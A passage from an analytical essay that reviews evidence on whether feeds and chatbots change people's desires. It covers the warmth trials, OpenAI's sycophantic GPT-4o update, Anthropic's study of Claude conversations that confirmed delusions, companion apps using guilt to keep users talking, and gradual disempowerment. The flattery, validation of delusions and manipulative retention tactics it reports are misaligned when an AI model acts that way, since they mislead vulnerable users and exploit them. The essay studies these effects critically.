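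Wanting and liking both peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model was a little below the dose with the strongest effect.

Developers usually train such models on people's ratings of short conversations, and warmth appeals most in the first few conversations. They may therefore select for a chatbot that people will like less and want more over the weeks. The growth in wanting would be a side effect of training for immediate approval, like the accidental drift under a myopic recommender, though a developer who sells subscriptions might still welcome it.

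Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who talked to one of the versions only once and answered questions a month later. The conversation had no detectable effect on their wish for an AI companion. Either one conversation is not enough to create the wish, or the wish faded within the month. The people who had talked for four weeks answered their last questions at the end of the trial, so we don't know how long their attachment lasted.

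### Loneliness

In Kirk's trial, a month with a warm version of a chatbot, compared with a cold one, had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or on loneliness and social contact (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). If the chatbot had made people less lonely, they might reasonably have accepted some dependence on it. People who talked about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics.

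For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. They varied whether it communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They first reported that voice seemed to reduce loneliness, but their revised analysis detected no significant effect of either variation on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

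People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so heavy use may cause loneliness or result from it. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, comparing the versions cannot show the effect of having one.

In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal, according to the University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

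These results count against the idea that machines have made people content. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day and remains as lonely as before still has a reason to look for something better. However, the trial lasted only two weeks, and the students were new to their university. People who have given up on human company might respond differently.

### Why some trials found effects and others did not

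| Trial | Length | What the researchers changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Turned ranking off | Different posts and less use, but no change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Turned ranking on or off | Opinions on current issues moved only when it went on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | Moved hostile posts up or down | Small change in warmth towards the other party |
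| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | Replaced the ranking with calmer ones | Very small fall in polarisation |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Made a chatbot warmer or colder | More attachment, but no gain in well-being |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Varied a chatbot's voice and topics | No significant effect |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Gave people a chatbot, a human partner or a journal | Only the human partner reduced loneliness |

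The strength of the change explains the pattern better than the length of the trial does. A ten-day trial found an effect on polarisation, while a three-month one did not. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people hostile, whereas a chronological feed changes the mix of posts in several ways at once, and some of these may cancel out. Kirk and colleagues altered a chatbot's whole manner towards its user, which is a bigger change than giving it a voice.

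Outcomes closer to the system itself also changed more. Time on the app, the accounts people followed and fondness for the chatbot all changed quite readily. Opinions about the week's news changed less, and party loyalty and well-being hardly changed at all. Changing what most people want would mean changing the desires that proved hardest to change in these trials, though weeks may be too short to change them.

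Few trials kept measuring people after the change had ended. Allcott and colleagues did, and about two-thirds of the effect had gone within three weeks of the payments stopping. Among people who had a single conversation, Kirk detected no effect on the wish for an AI companion after a month. Gauthier's results suggest a lasting effect, but it came through accounts that people had chosen to follow and could unfollow at any time.

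## Records of systems in ordinary use

Companies that run feeds and chatbots have records of hundreds of millions of people using them over years without being paid to, whereas a trial can follow a few thousand volunteers for some months. These records are directly relevant to the practice premise, that systems already in use change people. But people chose how much to use each system and what for, so heavy users may have differed from everyone else before they started.

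### Posting for likes

People often compare social media to a Skinner box, the cage in which a laboratory rat presses a lever for food, with posts as the lever presses and likes as the food. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the comparison on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half of these people used Instagram, and the others posted pictures on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion or gardening.

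Rats press a lever faster when presses bring more food, because they then miss more food with every pause. The model applies the same reasoning to the time between posts. In the model, posting takes effort, especially in quick succession, and waiting means missing likes. After each post, the model calculates whether the likes received outweighed the effort and the likes missed while waiting. It then updates its estimate of the person's average reward and adjusts how long the person will wait before posting again. A higher average reward makes the optimal wait shorter.

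To fit the model to one person, the researchers fed in that person's likes in order and searched for the three numbers that brought the model's predicted gaps between posts closest to the real ones. These were how fast the person learns, how long they wait at the beginning and how much the effort of posting bothers them. The researchers then compared the fitted model with a simpler one in which likes make no difference and each person has an average gap. Extra adjustable numbers make any data easier to match, so the comparison penalised the learning model for having more of them. It still did better for about 70 per cent of the Instagram users. Their gaps were about eight hours, or 18 per cent, shorter when the model estimated that their average reward was high rather than low.

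The learning model describes most of these people better than the simpler model does, but this does not show that likes made them post. Someone on a long holiday may post more often and also take pictures that people like more, and the extra posts would look in the model like an effect of the likes. The 18 per cent figure may also be partly circular, because each person's average reward was estimated using a model already fitted to that person's gaps. In a separate test without the model, past likes helped to predict the next gap even after allowing for earlier gaps, but a holiday could explain that too.

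Lindström and colleagues therefore added an experiment in which they controlled the likes. For 25 minutes, 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted. They waited about 11 per cent longer between posts when each post received 0 to 9 likes than when it received 10 to 19. This is good evidence that likes can speed up posting, at least over a short period.

Later work shows why a model's good fit to behaviour does not identify the process that produced it. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models on the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They explored the data of 1,138 users, published their plan of analysis, and then repeated the analysis on the other 1,558. The best models combined learning from likes with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent rate regardless of likes, and these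 models fitted better than Lindström's.

Turner and colleagues then used each model to generate artificial posting records. Only the models that included learning reproduced the shorter wait seen in the real records after an unexpectedly popular post. Learning from likes therefore seems to be part of the explanation, though the effect was small. The people who posted most often relied more on habit. But a steady rate of posting need not be a habit in the ordinary sense, since an election campaign or a job in publicity could keep someone posting steadily for months. The researchers found no link between any of this and well-being.

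These studies extend the means premise from hospital wards to people who can leave, but only for acts, and the rewards came from other users rather than from a system that had learned how to give them. A change in what people say would be closer to a change in what they want. Some researchers have argued that likes encourage people to express more moral outrage, and Lindström and colleagues suggest that learning from rewards could be the mechanism. *Morality in the anthropocene*, a review article, argues more broadly that people's evolved moral psychology makes them easy to exploit with algorithms and outrageous content. Neither posting model can test whether likes encourage outrage, because both treat an angry post and a picture of a garden as the same act. A study comparing the content of posts would also have to account for the news, since a political scandal can make people both angrier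 and more likely to like angry posts.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Developers also train chatbots partly on users' approval. Williams and colleagues had shown with simulated users that such training can produce flattery and deception. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, flattery appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

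During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, based on things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

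An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60 per cent, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, although the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal and nobody has told the model to flatter.

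The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the model. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

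The episode is good evidence that a deployed system can become more manipulative without anyone intending it. The evidence that the thumbs-up data caused this is weaker, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. Neither account includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, or a measurement of whether a few days of flattery altered what users believed or wanted.

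The method of testing matters as much as the training. OpenAI used a small group's reactions to help decide which version everyone would get, and Krueger and colleagues had found that this kind of selection can favour behaviour that training does not reward. In this case, the flattery was so crude that people complained within days. A subtler version that pleased users without making the expert testers uneasy would probably have passed the same checks. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the quantitative results are good.

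### One and a half million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from a single week in December 2025. The team included researchers from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and from the University of Toronto.

The researchers used software to read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in three categories: the user's beliefs, value judgements and actions. The researchers wanted to know whether people were losing touch with reality or with their own values. They cite Carl Rogers and share his view that people have to discover their values for themselves, so a chatbot that gives moral verdicts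 can score badly even if the verdicts are sound.

The ratings mostly measure a conversation's potential to distort someone's judgement. A doctor has this potential with every patient, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether the patient comes to harm depends on what the doctor does. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, the software also checked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

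| Category | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that distortion happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Some press reports treated potential distortion as actual distortion. The news site Futurism wrote that one conversation in 1,300 had "led to reality distortion", but that figure counts conversations with severe potential for it.

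Rates this low can still mean large numbers. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day. At their rate of 0.076 per cent, severe potential to distort beliefs would arise in

100,000,000 × 0.00076 = 76,000 conversations a day.

At a rate of 0.048 per cent, signs of actual distortion would appear in 48,000 conversations. The number of people may be smaller, since one troubled person might account for dozens of conversations. The calculation also applies Claude's rate to a chatbot that may behave differently and attract different users.

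The rates are approximate. When people rated a sample of the same material on the four-level scale, over 95 per cent of the software's ratings were within one level of theirs. By that measure, a rating of "severe" agrees with one of "moderate", so it is little help in estimating how many cases are severe. The first screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations rated moderate or severe, which would make the reported rates too low.

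The potential for problems was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where it was moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of cases. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people sent such messages and regretted it at once, and a common complaint was "it wasn't me".

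Claude seldom tried to steer anyone. People asked whether they were wrong or what they should do, and usually accepted the answer. In its summary, Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude went along with it. This may be harder to prevent than steering by an adviser with a hidden aim, because refusing to answer would often be unhelpful. It is also hard to tell from a transcript whether Claude weakened someone's judgement or whether an indecisive person came looking for help.

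Value judgements matter most to the strongest form of the worry, and the software found no signs of actual distortion in them. This is limited reassurance, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the person recognised it and said so in the same conversation. It would have missed anyone who had taken on Claude's values and was happy with them. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not check whether small influences added up over months.

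### Higher ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a person's beliefs, judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. Ratings were below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own. But people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

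The most obvious explanation is that people like being agreed with, but people who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may also be grateful for almost any reply. The data can't be used to tell these explanations apart, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Under either explanation, a developer who trained a model directly on these ratings would be rewarding the conversations that the study identifies as worrying.

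Anthropic's training uses a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would prefer and supplies a reward based on its prediction. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgement. Claude wrote 32 replies for each conversation, and the preference model chose among them. Its choices did not make replies that took over the user's judgement much more or less common. This preference model had also been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness, which may explain why it did not favour these replies as users did.

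Rated conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June, though they stayed below 10 per cent of the total. Anthropic had released new models shortly before this rise, but the increase continued over several months instead of happening all at once. A shift towards personal topics did not fully explain the increase either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

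Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The people who give feedback may also have changed. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people have a reason to complain about bad code, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the feedback. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models, which makes a change in the users or in the ratings somewhat more plausible. The company says it cannot tell which explanation is right.

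### Delusions during heavy use

Some of the Claude conversations resemble cases that journalists had already reported. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy responded to an article by Kashmir Hill about people whom a chatbot's answers "sent … spiraling". In the most serious conversations, users described technical glitches or chance meetings, and Claude treated these events as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. In others, it agreed that the user was a prophet or a divine being. Such exchanges could go on for dozens of messages, as the user built a more elaborate story on each confirmation.

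Some users then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most kept believing. Their continued belief looks like a small-scale example of the lack of correction that the strongest form of the worry requires. But many of these people were frightened or isolated rather than peaceful and content, and their relatives and colleagues often had reason to notice that something was wrong.

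Heavy chatbot use could as easily be a symptom of a delusion as a cause. A man who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid friends who doubt him and spend the night talking to a chatbot because no one else will listen. Journalists also learn of these cases after something has gone wrong. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would develop delusions in any month even without chatbots, so a collection of cases cannot show whether chatbots have increased the number.

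A chatbot might start a delusion, make an existing one worse, or merely be present while it develops. The transcripts fit the second possibility best, since they show the chatbot agreeing and the user then going further. They rarely show what the person believed beforehand, or what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. A much better test would compare similar people whose chatbots differed in how readily they agreed, but assigning vulnerable people to the more agreeable chatbot would be unethical.

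### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

General-purpose chatbots such as Claude mostly help with work, while companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

In three sets of real conversations between people and software, 11 to 23 per cent of the conversations contained a farewell, as did more than half of the longest ones. An app can therefore use a goodbye as a sign that someone is about to leave, and the most engaged users say goodbye most often.

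The researchers then tested six popular apps with 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the users, although the abstract describes the farewells as real. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and then said goodbye. In 37 per cent of cases, the companion replied with an emotional appeal. It might make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?") or offer to show a selfie it had just taken.

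The audit documents the apps' replies but does not establish what caused them. Firms may have written the appeals into the companions' instructions, or training may have favoured them because they kept people talking. A language model could also have picked them up from human writing, in which lovers and friends often protest at a parting. The firms have an obvious motive, since longer conversations bring in more money, but that is not evidence of how the replies came about. The use of GPT-4o to simulate users may also have affected the results, since it may not say goodbye as a lonely person would after a year with the same companion.

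De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments with 3,300 American adults to test whether the appeals work. Manipulative replies increased how much people did after saying goodbye by as much as 14 times. The multiple is so large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The appeals also made people more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it to others, which Skinner would have called countercontrol. A firm that judged its companion app by the length of each conversation would keep the appeals, but it might drop them if it looked at how many users remained a year later.

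### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising gives firms a further reason to prolong conversations. When De Freitas and colleagues examined the six companion apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and five of the six sold premium extras. The exception was Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose.

A flat monthly subscription brings in the same amount whether the user talks for ten minutes a day or three hours, and longer conversations use more of the firm's computing power. Because the firm needs the user to renew, it has some reason to care whether the user is satisfied. With advertising, each extra minute is another chance to show an ad. Advertisers will also pay more if the conversation changes what people buy, and Tang and Shin's experiment suggests that a chatbot can do this without most people realising.

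This strengthens the firm's motive, but the incentive premise is about the system. A chatbot has an incentive to change its users only if the firm trains or selects it for the time users spend or the purchases they make, and advertisements in an app do not show whether the firm does this.

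## Arguments about the long run: whether effects add up and whether people correct them

Most of the effects researchers have measured are small. Six months of calmer feeds, for example, narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two American parties by 1.5 points out of 100. A small effect can still become large if a system repeats it every week and little of it fades in between.

### How small effects add up

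Suppose a system moves someone's attitude by s points a week on a 100-point scale, and a fraction r of the accumulated shift survives from each week to the next. The shift is s after one week, s + rs after two, and s + rs + r²s after three. After n weeks it is

s(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total settles at s/(1 − r). The table shows the result when the system moves people by half a point a week.

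| Fraction that survives each week (r) | After 4 weeks | After 6 months | After 5 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 46.3 | 50 |

Doubling the weekly effect would double the final total, whereas raising r, the share of the shift that persists from one week to the next, from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply it by ten. Persistence therefore matters more than the size of any one effect. It also determines how quickly people recover. If the system stopped, half of the shift would be gone within seven weeks at r = 0.9, but only after about sixteen months at r = 0.99.

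A four-week trial can hardly distinguish these two cases, since the shift would be 1.7 points in one and 2.0 in the other. Researchers would have to run the trial for much longer or, more cheaply, switch the system off and measure how fast the effect fades.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did something close to this when they paid people to use social media less. After the payments ended, the reduction shrank from 19 minutes a day in the first three weeks to 12 in the next three. About 63 per cent of the effect remained after three weeks, or roughly 86 per cent from one week to the next. If the same effect were added every week and faded at that rate, the total would level off at about seven times one week's effect. This estimate is rough, and changes in scrolling time may fade faster or slower than changes in desire.

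The trial of calmer feeds also suggests that r is well below 1, because its authors thought the effect had levelled off within about three months. In thirteen weeks, an effect gets 94 per cent of the way to its final size if r is 0.8, but only 12 per cent if r is 0.99.

But both trials treated scattered individuals, whose friends and colleagues carried on as before and could draw them back to their old habits. If a system changed everyone in a town at once, fewer unchanged people would be left to do this, so more of the shift might last from week to week. People can also prolong an effect themselves, as users of X did when they followed accounts that the ranked feed had shown them. The trials make it unlikely that effects add up quickly for one person using one app, but they are weaker evidence about a whole society.

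### Many methods, each with a good reason

Jacques Ellul, a professor of law at Bordeaux, expected such a society to come about without anybody planning it. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) uses "technique" for any standardised means of getting a result. Ellul's human techniques included teaching methods, vocational guidance, propaganda, entertainment and sport. Specialists develop each one to meet a particular need. A film director wants to move an audience, and a careers adviser wants to find a school-leaver a suitable job. Neither claims to be working on the whole person, so "every technique can assert its innocence", and people never have a clear reason to protest.

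Ellul compared the combined effect to several spotlights trained on one actor. Each light has its own colour and direction, and nobody can predict the result by examining each light alone. He insisted that no technician directs the combined effect, and that some technicians would disapprove if they noticed what was happening. He also thought brain surgery and truth serums were a "red herring", because they alarmed the public and drew attention away from ordinary methods that could reach everyone.

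Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician, cited Ellul in *Progress versus Liberty* (1971) and argued similarly that control would arrive in small, well-meant steps. He later killed three people with bombs in the name of this cause.

Ellul's evidence was much weaker than his idea. He described assembly-line workers who felt uneasy at first and thought of leaving, but stayed because they needed the wage. Later they told pollsters they were satisfied, and the thought of change could frighten them. Ellul took this as a sign that the work had reshaped them, though he allowed that it might not have reshaped every worker. A simpler explanation for the polls is that the unhappiest workers had left before anyone asked them.

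He also explained away dissent, arguing that a frustrated man who reads a rebellious novel finds his anger so well expressed that he no longer needs to act on it, and that protest movements do the same for millions. On this view, contentment is a sign of adaptation and rebellion only releases frustration, so no behaviour could count as evidence against the theory.

His point about convergence is more useful because researchers can test it by measuring whether a person's feed, chatbot, games and shopping apps push them in the same direction. Trials that change one system at a time cannot detect this, and hardly any trials have changed several at once.

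### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a plot or a sudden takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well both because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they need human work. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI did most of the work, this dependence would disappear, and people would lose much of their power to make demands. The paper gives the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to listen to them less.

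The argument about culture bears most directly on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and art as variants that compete to spread, somewhat like genes. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help people, while others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed people to carry them. A custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it, which roughly limited how harmful a custom could become.

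AI could weaken this limit in two ways. Software can create and spread ideas without people, so an idea might survive because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of how it affects people. Software can also test variations of an idea much faster than people can learn to recognise the bad ones. Society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive games, a learned resistance that Kulveit and colleagues call "cultural antibodies".

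Their example of an idea that machines help to spread is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the data used to train later models. Unrelated models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The authors admit that it has done little harm. It is also a weak example of culture spreading independently of people, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it entertaining.

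Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions may not restrain unhealthy ones, because influence between institutions can work in either direction. A state can regulate firms, but firms can also lobby the state, and the tobacco industry spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one place can also move it to another. If machines take people's jobs and the state supports those people from taxes on AI, they become dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative culture, it gains power over what they see and hear.

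This argument differs from the strongest form of the worry, because people could lose their influence over the economy and the state while wanting the same things they want now, and they might be furious about the loss. Kulveit and colleagues add a reason why correction might fail even if people noticed a change and disliked it. Their argument depends on AI replacing people in most kinds of work. It rests on reasoning and historical comparison, and they offer no measurements of culture becoming less dependent on people. For now, apps need human users to provide money or attention.

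### Why approval proves so little

The endorsement problem is that people judge a change in their desires using the desires that the change gave them. Suppose that 90 per cent of people approve of a change that was good for them, and 85 per cent approve of one that was bad. Someone who thinks good and bad changes are equally likely, and then learns that a person approves of a change, should raise the probability that it was good from 50 per cent to only about 51.

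By the same calculation, we shouldn't conclude that a machine has manipulated people just because they are content. A good education also leaves people pleased with the desires it gave them. Since approval is weak evidence for or against manipulation, we need other evidence.

One test is to tell people where a desire came from and see whether they still approve of it. Another is to have them live without the system for a month and then ask whether they want it back. If a woman knows that an app encouraged her interest in celebrity quarrels because it kept her scrolling, and she still enjoys them after a month away, that is much better evidence that she approves of the interest than if she just says she is happy. The limits that people in Allcott's trial set for themselves suggest that much heavy use of social media fails these tests.

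These tests only help if somebody thinks to run them. A blog post from ABAI, the international association of behaviour analysts, says that people chase immediate rewards and respond poorly to harm that is delayed or uncertain, and the harm from a slow change in desires would be both. The essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a further difficulty for Kulveit's account. If people's ability to reason together has already declined, they may be unable to recognise that their institutions are drifting or to agree on a remedy.

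The tests also need a comparison group of people whom the system has not changed. Early on there would be many such people, which is a reason to doubt that a gradual change would go unnoticed. People would change at different speeds, some would avoid the system, and parents would find their children strange and say so. The endorsement problem becomes severe only once nearly everyone has changed and few people remember the alternative. C. S. Lewis imagined conditioners who would bring this about on purpose, but a system would have to do it by accident, and for a long time many people could still object.

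### Whether rival influences cancel out

A person who uses ten apps is under ten influences, besides those of family, work and friends. If these influences pull in different directions, they may largely cancel out. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether each week's half-point push goes up or down. The typical distance from the starting point then settles at

s / √(1 − r²),

which is about 3.5 points when r is 0.99. Pushes that all went the same way would have moved the person 50 points.

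Competition therefore protects people against changes that only some systems promote, but not against changes that benefit all of them. If one feed makes a man more conservative and another makes him more liberal, the effects may cancel out and leave his politics unchanged. He might still become less patient, because every app that earns money from the time he spends on it gains if he finds it harder to sit through a quiet evening. This is the most plausible version of Ellul's convergence, and it requires no co-ordination between firms.

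People also tire of rewards. If the first week's push is half a point and each later push is a tenth weaker than the last, the pushes add up to only 5 points, even if none of the shift fades. But people in Kirk's trial grew sadder about leaving the warm chatbots even as they enjoyed them less, so boredom doesn't necessarily make people quit. A learning system can also switch to a new reward when people tire of the old one.

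People who leave an app put pressure on its maker if they have a better one to switch to. When companion apps used guilt-inducing goodbyes, people kept talking a little longer but became more inclined to quit. If every rival app used the same trick, people could escape it only by giving up such apps altogether.

### Whether this differs from upbringing

Ellul answered the objection that machines should not be singled out because all upbringing changes desires and nobody chooses the culture they are born into. He argued that being subject to one influence is no reason to submit to another, and that the loose pressure of a village or family differs from the calculated, precise pressure of a method designed to work.

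His first reply is sound, but it shows only that new influences need their own justification. The second identifies a real difference, though Ellul exaggerated it, since families and churches have also used calculated methods. A user cannot argue with a ranking as a child can with her parents, and the engineers who built it may not know what behaviour it has come to encourage.

Some defenders of rapid AI development also object that nobody is wronged if machines gain power lawfully, as people hire them, trade with them and hand over decisions, and everyone involved agrees. They would condemn machines that seized power by force.

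Consent matters a good deal, and it would be patronising to ignore it just because one disapproves of what people choose. But people can agree to each step without ever agreeing to the result. A man may let a chatbot draft his letters, then choose his holidays and later settle his quarrels, without anyone asking whether he wants to stop making decisions. His later agreement is also less informative if the earlier steps influenced what he wants. His grandchildren will also live with the result, though they haven't agreed to any of the steps.

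### Slow adoption and organised resistance

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to have time to respond to AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from its effects on society. Somebody has to turn the model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Benefits and harms arise only when people deploy the technology, which gives individuals, firms and governments many chances to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk based on the same work, Narayanan says AI will transform society over decades.

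This is a good argument about hospitals and factories, which change slowly, but it is less reassuring about feeds and chatbots, which anyone can start using in a minute. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of weekly users in less than two and a half years. The two authors accept a similar limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

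They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The strongest form of the worry doesn't depend on whether this is right, because a chatbot that is present in someone's life every day, as no salesman could be, need not argue better than a skilled salesman.

Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, the ability to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw. They note that AI companions and some of the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected had not happened by 2025. That is a sensible reason to distrust predictions, including predictions that people will become contented but unfree. But resilience works only if people can tell that something has gone wrong, and a change in desires is harder to notice than a bank failure or a stolen password.

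Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that strengthens a trend but ignore the feedback that would slow it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost their work or independence to it. He also expects results to differ between the European Union, China and the United States, because their institutions are very different.

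Kulveit and colleagues think AI-run surveillance and policing could predict and prevent a revolt. That is possible in a dictatorship, but it is harder to see how such a system would come about in a country where millions of voters were already angry.

The history of machine-breaking is less relevant to the strongest form of the worry. Those workers knew they were losing their wages, a grievance that people gradually coming to enjoy a new way of life would not have. Smoking is a closer comparison, because tobacco creates the desire that keeps people buying it. Americans smoke far less than they did in the 1960s, so a society can turn against a habit that many of its members crave. But the decline took decades, and doctors' ability to count the deaths from smoking helped bring it about.

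### The fight over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had become too flattering for a few days that April, and some users were strongly attached to it. They protested, some comparing the removal to losing a friend, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

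This looks like an example of the last premise in the strongest form of the argument, that people don't correct the effects, because the people most affected by a product defended it against the company that wanted to replace it. But their attachment alone doesn't show that the model had changed what they wanted. People also protest when a brewery changes its recipe or a council closes a library, and some users simply preferred GPT-4o's writing. The protesters were also a vocal minority, so their reaction doesn't show how most users felt.

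The episode is more informative about who can correct such a system. Users could not keep the model running because only OpenAI had it. The company's first decision showed that users can influence it, and its second that this influence has limits. A firm that can withdraw a model against its users' wishes can end a harmful attachment, but it can also impose a change that users would be right to resist.

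### What the law would catch

European law comes closest to a general ban on manipulation by machine. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

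The Act's ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, whether or not that is their aim, and its preamble mentions harms that build up over time. A chatbot that learned by itself to talk lonely people out of their savings could therefore fall under the ban, even if the firm behind it meant no harm.

The ban would be much harder to apply to a population that had gradually become contented and passive. A regulator would have to identify the technique, show what people would have decided without it, and prove significant harm to people who said they were fine. The second step requires a comparison group, which usually only the firm can create. The word "purposefully" may also make the ban harder to apply when a system has drifted into an effect without any training that favoured it.

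The bans have applied since February 2025, and the Act has allowed fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover since August 2025. Fines that large would worry any firm, but they are little guide to how regulators would treat a slow change with no obvious victim.

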